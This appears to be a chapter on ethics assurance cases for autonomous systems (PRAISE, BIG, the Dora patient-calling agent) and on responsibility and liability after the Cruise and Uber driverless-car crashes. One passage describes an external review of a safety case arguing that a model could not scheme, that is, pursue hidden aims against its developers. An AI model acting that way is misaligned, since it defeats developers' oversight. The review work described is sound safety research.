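Porter and colleagues define acceptability in their template, PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"). Its top goal is that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. This is true if none of the people affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The test is whether an objection is reasonable, because somebody will object to almost any technology. The idea comes from the philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who justify social arrangements by what free and equal people could agree to, or could not reasonably reject.

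A claim about justice directly supports the top goal, and claims about benefit, harm and human autonomy support the claim about justice.

For *benefit*, the developer lists each group that should gain and shows what kind of benefit it will receive, how likely the benefit is, how much it matters to the group and whether it will last. Porter and colleagues adopt Hansson's principle that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", so a forecast of cleaner air would need supporting measurements.

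For *harm*, the developer does the same with each hazard, using severity in place of importance. Harms include anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination, lost work and environmental damage as well as injury. The developer claims only that the system causes no *unjustified* harm, because almost every useful activity carries some risk.

The claim about *human autonomy* covers people in direct contact with the system. The system should not manipulate or deceive them, and it should respond to considerations they would endorse. For example, an autonomous taxi carrying a lone passenger at night might decline to pick up a drunken stag party. People should be able to give informed consent or, where asking everyone is impractical, have a trusted regulator give it for them. They should also be able to stop or avoid a malfunctioning machine.

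These arguments produce three tables, one each, showing who gains, who bears which risks and whose choices the system restricts. The justice argument uses the three tables together.

*Transparency* supports every branch. It includes access to information about how the machine works and why people made particular decisions during development. Porter and colleagues judge this information by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation, which require a speaker to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give the right amount of information. They don't yet have a method for determining the right amount, and they point out that a developer can distract people by giving them too much.

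### A taxi service from the railway station

Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE with an imaginary driverless taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station to destinations within a five-mile-wide area. The groups affected include passengers, pedestrians, residents, human taxi drivers, workers, the companies involved and the city council. The table adds evidence that a reviewer could ask for.

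| Branch | Example of a claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Disabled passengers can travel more easily | Waiting times and refused trips for wheelchair users, compared with existing taxis |
| Harm | The taxis do not expose some pedestrians to more danger than others | Crashes, near misses and detection rates by skin tone and mobility aid |
| Autonomy | Residents do not have to change how they walk | Observation of the same streets before and after launch |
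| Transparency | Investigators can find out why taxis fail to give way at a certain junction | Records of software changes and of decisions about training data |
| Justice | Human taxi drivers do not bear only the costs | Earnings before and after launch; take-up of retraining |

The evidence on autonomy is the most likely to be missing. The developer can show that residents have not changed how they walk only if someone recorded how they walked before the taxis arrived, because nobody can collect that data later. Porter and colleagues expect such baselines to be scarce and recommend that the team record the uncertainty in the tables.

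Missing this evidence could also distort the argument about harm. If some older residents find the taxis frightening and stop walking near the station, pedestrian injuries might fall because fewer vulnerable people are on the street. The lower figures would seem to support the claim about harm, even though they resulted from the service restricting these residents' freedom.

### Settling trade-offs between groups

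The justice argument has three stages. The team first removes problematic combinations of roles, an idea Porter and colleagues take from Hansson's ethical risk analysis. No group should bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for a minimal benefit should receive compensation. The team then checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities. For example, if the taxis drew customers away from a cheaper service, people on low incomes might have to go further for affordable transport.

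Finally, representatives of the affected groups and a team from several disciplines discuss whether the remaining distribution is acceptable. They compare their judgements about this service, general ethical principles and practical facts with one another, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise. Rawls called this end point *reflective equilibrium*. In the taxi example, residents might agree if the council published air-quality measurements and promised to reconsider the service if the air fell below an agreed standard.

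This makes PRAISE more flexible than Koopman and Widen's safety constraints. If the taxis slightly increased the danger to pedestrians but gave them cleaner air, a fixed limit on pedestrian risk would rule the service out. Under PRAISE, the pedestrians could accept the added risk because they also benefit. That may be sensible if they understand what they are agreeing to, but PRAISE also allows a wealthy operator to compensate people for danger it could have removed. A team could prevent this by setting minimum safety limits first and negotiating only within them.

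The discussion also cannot quite establish the top goal, which concerns what people could *reasonably* reject, because a meeting shows only what the people present accepted. A night cleaner who could not attend may have a better objection than anyone present, and a taxi company may refuse to agree for purely selfish reasons. Porter and colleagues recommend strong representation for the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on what everyone could justify to everyone else. Somebody must still decide which objections are reasonable, and GSN has no symbol for showing who decides.

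### A voice agent that phones patients

Researchers have tried PRAISE on Dora, a product made by Ufonia that telephones hospital patients, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports their interim findings. Twelve National Health Service trusts had commissioned Dora when the paper was published. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the University of York and three at Ufonia.

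The team worked through the template in four workshops. They listed benefits and risks for patients, clinicians, healthcare providers and Ufonia, examined how Dora limits the autonomy of patients and clinicians, and gathered evidence for their claims.

The evidence was strongest for patients. In a study of calls after cataract surgery, Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom an ophthalmologist would have flagged and cleared 86% of the others. The ophthalmologist had not seen Dora's decisions. In routine use, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment. At one service, the average wait for follow-up was six weeks before Dora was introduced, and the target afterwards was three to four. People who could not use Dora, perhaps because they spoke no English, might therefore still have benefited from the time it freed.

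Taking routine calls away from clinicians could harm them, which surprised the team because it had assumed the change would help. Clinicians who see only difficult cases may burn out sooner, and trainees lose practice. Individual clinicians also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but could be blamed for its mistakes. Giving them more control would reduce the benefit, because Dora can call 80 patients at once and no clinician could intervene in 80 conversations.

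The team proposed letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and clarifying clinicians' responsibilities. These proposals are practical, and a conventional safety analysis might well have missed the clinicians' position. Kaas and colleagues do not report whether Ufonia or the hospitals adopted any of the proposals.

The team assessing Dora could not establish the central claim about fairness. They found no clearly problematic combination of roles, but this finding assumed that Dora's limits on patients and clinicians were not "undue", and they left open what "undue" means in a hospital. The NHS already decides many procedures without asking individual clinicians, so the limits may be ordinary, but they may also add to an existing unfairness. The team also had no common scale for comparing a clinician's loss of control with a patient's convenience.

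Dora failed to flag about 6% of the patients whom the ophthalmologist would have flagged. The team had not yet investigated how safe human-made calls are, so readers cannot tell whether Dora is safer than the calls it replaces. The team also planned to bring in patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later, so these workshops did not test whether the affected groups would agree.

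### Joining ethics to safety evidence

PRAISE sets out what a developer should argue about fairness, but not how to show that a neural network detects pedestrians. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines PRAISE with two technical methods from York: SACE, which covers the safety of an autonomous system in its surroundings, and AMLAS, which covers the machine-learning components inside it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", because the argument balances safety with other ethical concerns, integrates social and technical arguments, and is grounded in established safety practice.

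For the station taxis, a developer could connect the methods as follows:

1. Under PRAISE, the affected groups agree that wheelchair users should face no more danger from the taxis than other pedestrians.
2. Under SACE, engineers work out what the taxi has to do. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so they require it to detect a wheelchair user at least 25 metres away.
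3. Under AMLAS, engineers show that the detection network meets this requirement on test images that include enough wheelchair users in varied conditions.

If the network fails the test, engineers can trace the failure to the fairness claim it undermines. Where one team publishes ethical principles and another tests software, the connection might go unnoticed.

SACE needs acceptance criteria from the ethical argument, but people cannot judge whether the remaining risks are fair until engineers have estimated them. Developers will therefore have to repeat the ethical discussion as results come in, which gets harder once they have spent money on a design.

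BIG seems to have been used mostly in academic work so far. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) base their approach on it in *What's Your Context*, which examines how to assure general-purpose AI in safety-critical settings, such as clinical assistants and software that explains an autonomous car's decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) cites it while reconsidering the foundations of safety cases for the most advanced AI models. *The BIG Argument*, the University of York's summary of the method, names no product that a developer has assured with it, and the university's page *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* names only Dora. Habli is also an author of PRAISE and the Dora study, so most of the published experience comes from people who helped create the approach.

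### When developers argue their own case

A developer usually writes the case for its own product and wants to reach a particular conclusion. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a discussion of expert views about advanced AI models, reports that writing a case forces researchers to state their assumptions and consider rare failures. But being told to build an argument for safety may encourage them to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest.

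The standard cautionary example in safety engineering is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. They missed the fire hazard that a careful case should have revealed.

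Ethics cases may be more vulnerable to this bias because no accident will show that a developer was wrong to decide that a restriction on residents is not "undue". A fire hazard, by contrast, is present or absent whatever the engineers believe, and an accident can eventually show that they were wrong.

Defenders reply that people can challenge a written argument. Porter and colleagues value assurance cases because they are explicit and, in their view, clear to readers without specialist knowledge. A critic can point to the claim that residents walk as they did before and ask for the evidence, which is much harder to do when a manager has assumed the same thing without writing it down.

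The reply is strongest when outsiders have time to use it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people reviewed DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case independently, then checked its logic, and finally developed the three most promising arguments for a different conclusion. Writing such counter-cases directly counteracts confirmation bias because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side. In total, the review took the equivalent of about four months of full-time work by one person, which is more time than most residents' groups could spare.

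*LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores automatic review by language models, presents a less optimistic view of lay readers than Porter and colleagues do. It describes manual review as demanding considerable expertise. Reviewers may have to piece the argument together from scattered documents, and can end up commenting more on the presentation than the reasoning. Both views can be partly right. For example, a resident can dispute a claim about her own street but probably cannot judge whether the detection tests included enough wheelchair users.

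Critics also need to be able to read the case. According to Wagner and Carlan, the self-driving company Aurora has published the first four levels of its safety argument. Wagner and Carlan published nine levels of their own template, but not the detailed templates for the supporting work. Outsiders can question the claims in the upper levels, but they cannot check the evidence unless the lowest levels are published too. For an ethics case, regulators could require developers to publish the objections raised by affected groups and the reasons for rejecting them, which would reveal few trade secrets.

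### Disputes inside a tidy diagram

The neat structure of an ethics case can make a political choice look like an engineering result. "Unjustified" harm, "undue" constraint and "equitable" distribution each fit in one box, and a reader who sees an arrow from evidence to the box may think somebody has measured the answer. In the Dora study, the finding about fairness depended on an unresolved meaning of "undue". Kaas and colleagues say so, but a one-page diagram for a hospital board might omit this.

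Deciding which affected groups to list is another hidden choice. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include miners who extract materials for the machine, workers who label its training images, and future generations. Leaving them out keeps the case manageable, but they warn that this can become "a form of wilful myopia". The Dora team left out environmental damage to limit the study's scope. That may be reasonable for a telephone service, but it would matter much more for a taxi fleet.

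Porter and colleagues also answer Luke Munn, who calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and impossible to enforce. They reply that PRAISE defines contested terms, fits into an engineering method and may eventually inform regulatory approval. Their answer on isolation is convincing, especially since BIG connects the principles to test results. Their answer on meaning is weaker, because the template has a box for defining words such as "equitable" but doesn't settle how much inequality they allow. Enforcement depends entirely on regulators, since a developer can abandon an unfavourable ethics case unless the law requires one.

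A useful safeguard would be to mark every claim that rests on a value judgement, such as "the restrictions on residents are not undue", and record who made the judgement, what alternatives they considered and any dissent. The developer could also attach an indicator to the claim, as Wagner and Carlan do for safety claims. For example, the operator would have to reopen a claim about fairness if wheelchair users waited 20% longer for a taxi than other passengers. People who disagree with the 20% threshold could then see it and argue for a different one.

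### Whether assurance cases improve decisions

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions, even about safety. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports a study of 19 practitioners, 16 of whom had prepared cases mainly about safety. One considered an open discussion between a case's authors and several reviewers the best way to gain confidence. Many others used checklists, often just to see whether the case addressed the required topics. Such a checklist can show that a developer forgot pedestrians, but not that the argument about pedestrians is wrong.

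Eleven of the practitioners had worked on cases that combined several properties, such as safety, security and reliability, so broader cases are feasible. One of the two who had combined safety and security described a negative experience. PRAISE combines far more concerns, most of which are harder to measure.

The study is about how practitioners become confident, not whether their confidence is justified. An attractive case could increase everyone's confidence in a bad system. To measure how a structured argument affects decisions, researchers would need to give similar panels the same evidence, with and without the argument, and see which panels noticed a serious flaw. Neither the practitioner study nor the Dora workshops made this comparison.

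Porter and colleagues propose judging their method by whether a team can complete the argument, discover issues that other methods miss, and make changes that treat people more fairly. The Dora workshops provide encouraging but incomplete evidence on each point. The team completed the template, although its key terms were undefined. They identified a neglected group but did not test whether another method would have found it too. They also suggested changes but did not report that anyone made them.

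In the longer term, Porter and colleagues would also check whether systems with ethics cases are more welcome and more widely adopted than those without. But popularity is a poor test of fairness, because the station taxis could please most of the city while making life worse for a few hundred people, the people the justice argument is meant to protect.

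## Assigning responsibility and liability for harm

Developers write an assurance case before anyone gets hurt. After a crash, people ask who was responsible, and they can mean several things by it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- *Causal responsibility* is being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one.
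- *Role responsibility* is having a task or duty, such as checking a map or reporting a crash.
- *Moral responsibility* is deserving blame or praise.
- *Legal liability* is owing compensation or facing punishment.

A machine can have tasks and cause harm. However, Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot deserve blame or be legally liable, so questions of blame and liability are always about people and institutions.

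### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and later filed the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
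|---|---|
| −2.9 s | A Nissan with a human driver hits the woman at about 22 mph. She had walked into the road against a red signal. |
| −0.78 s | She lands in front of the Cruise car, which is travelling at about 18 mph. |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car begins to brake. |
| 0 | It hits her. |
| 1.78 s | It stops. |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good. |

The car moved off because its software misjudged the point of impact. Just before the collision, its laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after the kind of side impact it had registered. It was already in that lane, but its map showed the edge of the lane in the wrong place. A side camera had the woman's feet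 and lower legs in view the whole time.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But it also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on, dragging her, without investigating.

Many people helped cause the dragging. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The map error meets this test, so whoever mislabelled the lane edge was one cause of the woman's injuries. Blame also requires control, foresight and a failure to meet a proper standard of care. The person who made the error probably deserves little blame, because few people would foresee that a wrong lane edge could lead to the dragging.

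Responsibility lies more plausibly with the people who let the car move off without first locating the person it had hit. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to portray the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. Any developer of a city taxi can foresee that it may hit a pedestrian and lose track of where they are, even though the way this woman came to be in front of the car was unusual. Exponent did not examine Cruise's safety culture, so we cannot tell from its analysis which individuals knew of this danger.

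The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault for the first collision. Cruise nevertheless paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews (2024) in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In most of those meetings, nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions, but internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it properly.

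According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it filed with NHTSA that day and out of another ten days after the crash. NHTSA required a description of what happened after the crash. It discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested from the company.

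Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024 the firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

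The two findings are hard to reconcile. Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noticed that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's. The admission is therefore stronger evidence than the report, although a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial.

Cruise paid three public penalties: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator (SFist, 2024), $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. All three, about $2.1 million in total, were for what the company had told regulators and not for the dragging itself, though California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). This makes sense in terms of role responsibility, because the duty to report was specific and clearly Cruise's,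 whereas the dragging resulted from several design decisions, none of which broke an equally specific rule.

### Whether responsibility gaps exist

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over some machines' actions to take responsibility for them. The argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee.
2. Nobody can fully control or foresee what a learning system does.
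3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So it can do harm for which nobody deserves blame, even where a person who did the same thing would.

Critics usually dispute the second step. A company chooses to put its car in a given street knowing that it may be unable to predict how the car will behave there. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground cannot excuse themselves by saying they didn't know which child it would bite. The philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly treats people as supervisors who direct these machines and can update them. Daniel Tigard argues that existing practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover such cases.

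This reply works well when the developer was careless. It is weaker when the developer tested thoroughly, disclosed the remaining risks and obtained approval, because releasing the system was a reasonable choice. Critics of the responsibility gap can call any harm an accident, like the failure of a well-made brake. Its defenders answer that a brake doesn't make decisions. If a careful company's car drove off with a woman underneath it, people would blame a human driver for doing the same, but nobody would deserve blame for what the car did.

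Both sides might agree on all the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether something is missing. The disagreement need not affect compensation, since the law can make someone pay without blaming them. It matters more to victims who want somebody to answer for what happened.

The Cruise case gives the responsibility-gap argument little support. Engineers seem to have specified that the car should pull over after a side impact, and they could have specified a different response. Responsibility was hard to assign because many people each controlled a small part of the outcome, which is an old problem in large organisations.

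Some philosophers welcome responsibility gaps because the gaps spare people from unfair blame and painful decisions. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) argue against leaving these gaps alone. They argue that if nobody has worked out who was responsible for what, people cannot learn from an accident and may blame the wrong person.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a nearby human who takes the blame when an autonomous system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The blame that person absorbs protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

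The usual example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Ryan and colleagues trace how the failures built up. The software repeatedly reclassified her and each time discarded her recorded path, so it could not predict the collision in time. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to check that its safety drivers were paying attention. The driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family.

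The driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, and an attentive driver might have stopped the car. They object to her alone being held criminally liable when engineering failures had made her job harder. Elish's idea better fits a driver who is given too little time to take over from an automated system, and so has a duty to prevent a crash but no practical way of doing so.

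A driverless taxi has no safety driver to blame for harm, but the company's employees can still be blamed. Prosecutors counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The prosecutors did not name these employees or explain what each had done, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise held the right people responsible or scapegoated others.

### Mapping responsibility

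The University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)* is a project to trace and allocate responsibility throughout a system's life. It aims to produce an assurance case showing that this allocation is "sufficient and is complete" (University of York).

Ryan and colleagues developed a method for diagramming the allocation of responsibility. The diagram connects each actor, which may be a machine, person or institution, to its tasks and the resources it uses, such as a map or a collision warning. The team then reviews every task using guidewords, including "missing", "late", "overloaded" and "misassigned". The table applies some of these guidewords to the Cruise case.

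| Task | Actor | Guideword | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the edge of the lane | Whoever made the map | Incorrect | The car rejected a lane it could have stayed in |
| Check for a trapped person before moving off | Car's software | Missing | The car dragged her |
| Alert staff that the full video was ready | Cruise's data system | Late | It was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff heard at 6:28 |
| Tell officials about the dragging | Staff at the briefings | Missing | They relied on the video |
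| Describe events after the crash in writing | Cruise | Partial | Two reports omitted the dragging |

The method is most valuable before an accident. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a team applied these tests to a safety driver's role and found it unachievable, they could still change it.

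Assigning blame after an accident is harder. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber's self-driving division morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis, because staff were under great pressure and felt unable to raise concerns. That is a good excuse for an individual engineer but a poor one for the company, since much of the pressure came from inside it. Ryan and colleagues recognise that such judgements may be highly subjective and that better criteria are needed.

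### What a record must contain

Investigators can trace responsibility only if somebody has kept the evidence. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes a device that would continuously save time-stamped sensor inputs, motor outputs and internal states, overwriting the oldest data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds the internal states of any ethical governor to the recorded data, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) presents a draft open standard.

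In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident to try out the investigation process. One volunteer wore a powered upper-body frame, others played witnesses, and volunteer investigators combined the witnesses' accounts with the robot's log. The investigators had to determine what happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. The Cruise case shows that answering each of these questions requires different records.

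To establish what happened, investigators need video and data on speed, braking and steering, all timed by a common clock. Exponent needed timings to a hundredth of a second because the car stopped for only 0.05 seconds before moving again.

Investigators need to know what the software determined and which rule it then applied. Video alone could not have shown them whether the car had failed to detect the collision, misjudged its location, or followed a remote operator's instruction. The record should therefore include the detected objects, the chosen response, the software and map versions, and any messages to and from remote staff.

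Preventing similar harm requires knowing why engineers chose to have the car pull over after a side impact, what alternatives they considered and who approved the choice. The car cannot record this information, so it has to come from design records, including the safety case.

Assigning blame also requires records of what people knew and when. Cruise's incident database logged which employees had opened it but not which photographs they had viewed. A forensic review also could not establish which video the company had shown California's motor vehicle department. Because of these gaps, Quinn Emanuel had to rely partly on employees' memories.

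The length of the record matters too. Some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds, which would have covered the Cruise crash because less than 17 seconds passed between the woman stepping into the road and the car's final stop. A 30-second record would be useless if a care robot gave a patient the wrong pill in the morning and the patient collapsed in the afternoon. But keeping a full day's video of someone's home seriously threatens their privacy, so designers might store the robot's internal decisions for longer than its images.

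Someone outside the company should also be able to get the data. On the night of the crash, Cruise gave police a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging, and in return the police let Cruise take the car instead of impounding it. The later briefings would have mattered much less if a rule had required Cruise to hand over the complete recording.

### Four legal answers

Legal systems differ in whom they make pay and in what an injured person has to prove.

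| Approach | Who pays | What the injured person must show |
|---|---|---|
| British law | The vehicle's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself |
| German law | The vehicle's keeper, normally through an insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation |
| "Computer driver" negligence | The manufacturer | A careful human would have driven differently |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A defect in the product caused the injury |

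Britain separates compensation from punishment. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, answerable to the regulator for how the car drives. A person in the car as its "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself. If the car asks them to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. This protects the user from being blamed for failures they had little control over, provided the time allowed is realistic.

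The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information from the government or give it false information, with a heavier penalty if somebody dies or is seriously hurt as a result. This offence would cover conduct like Cruise's more directly than a rule about driving.

German law divides the driver's former duties among three parties. The keeper, who runs the vehicle, must maintain it and is liable for injuries even when not at fault, up to €10 million per accident. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks and can face product-liability claims. The technical supervisor, who approves unusual manoeuvres remotely, is liable only if at fault, and the keeper must insure against that liability. An injured person can therefore be compensated without blaming the supervisor. But the supervisor could still be prosecuted for carelessness and is the only one of the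 three who must be human, so the risk of scapegoating remains.

Widen and Koopman propose that American courts treat the software as a "computer driver" and hold the manufacturer liable when that driver is negligent. They define negligence as failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. The victim's lawyers could then argue about driving, which juries understand, without having to find a flaw in a neural network.

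Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash suggests that, under the proposed human standard, the first impact would probably not count as negligent, but the dragging would. However, the car began braking about half a second after the woman landed in its lane, while Exponent allows a human 1.1 to 1.6 seconds just to react. If computers can react faster than people, a human standard may excuse collisions that a better computer would have avoided.

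The EU Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects, including those introduced by updates they control, even if they took every care. Once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or the product obviously malfunctioned, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The court may also have to presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

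These rules would have helped the woman in San Francisco a great deal, because the car obviously malfunctioned when it drove off with her underneath it. They help less when a machine's behaviour is only questionable, as when a care robot waits four minutes before calling for help.

### Whether an assurance case helps the victim

Ryan and colleagues expect courts to use a safety case in two ways. It can help establish where a risk arose and who was supposed to control it, which is useful to a victim. It can also show that engineers followed good practice, which may make it unreasonable to hold them liable.

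A safety case is most useful to a developer facing an ordinary negligence claim, where the issue is whether the company took reasonable care. Even there, Ryan and colleagues point out that experts have reached little consensus on good practice for machine learning, so a developer cannot simply point to an accepted standard. The safety case matters much less when someone claims from a British insurer or a German vehicle keeper, because the claimant can be compensated without proving that the developer was careless. The insurer may later want the safety case to help recover the money from the manufacturer.

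A candid safety case can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Suppose a developer lists "person trapped under the car after a side impact" as a hazard but dismisses it as too rare to address. After such a crash, the victim's lawyers can use the safety case to prove that the company knew of the danger. If the company had never listed the hazard, it could try to argue that the crash was unforeseeable. Companies therefore have some incentive to leave such hazards out, which would make the safety case worse at preventing accidents.

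Regulators can reduce that incentive by treating the omission of a foreseeable hazard as a failure in its own right. Lawmakers can also separate accident investigation from litigation. American law, for example, bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident in a damages suit but lets them use its factual findings.

Safety engineers want a "just culture", in which staff report mistakes without fear of unfair blame. This is hard to sustain if injured people can get compensation only by proving that a member of staff was careless. Paying victims without proof of fault removes much of the conflict, because they no longer need an engineer's admission of a mistake, such as mislabelling a lane, to get their medical bills paid.
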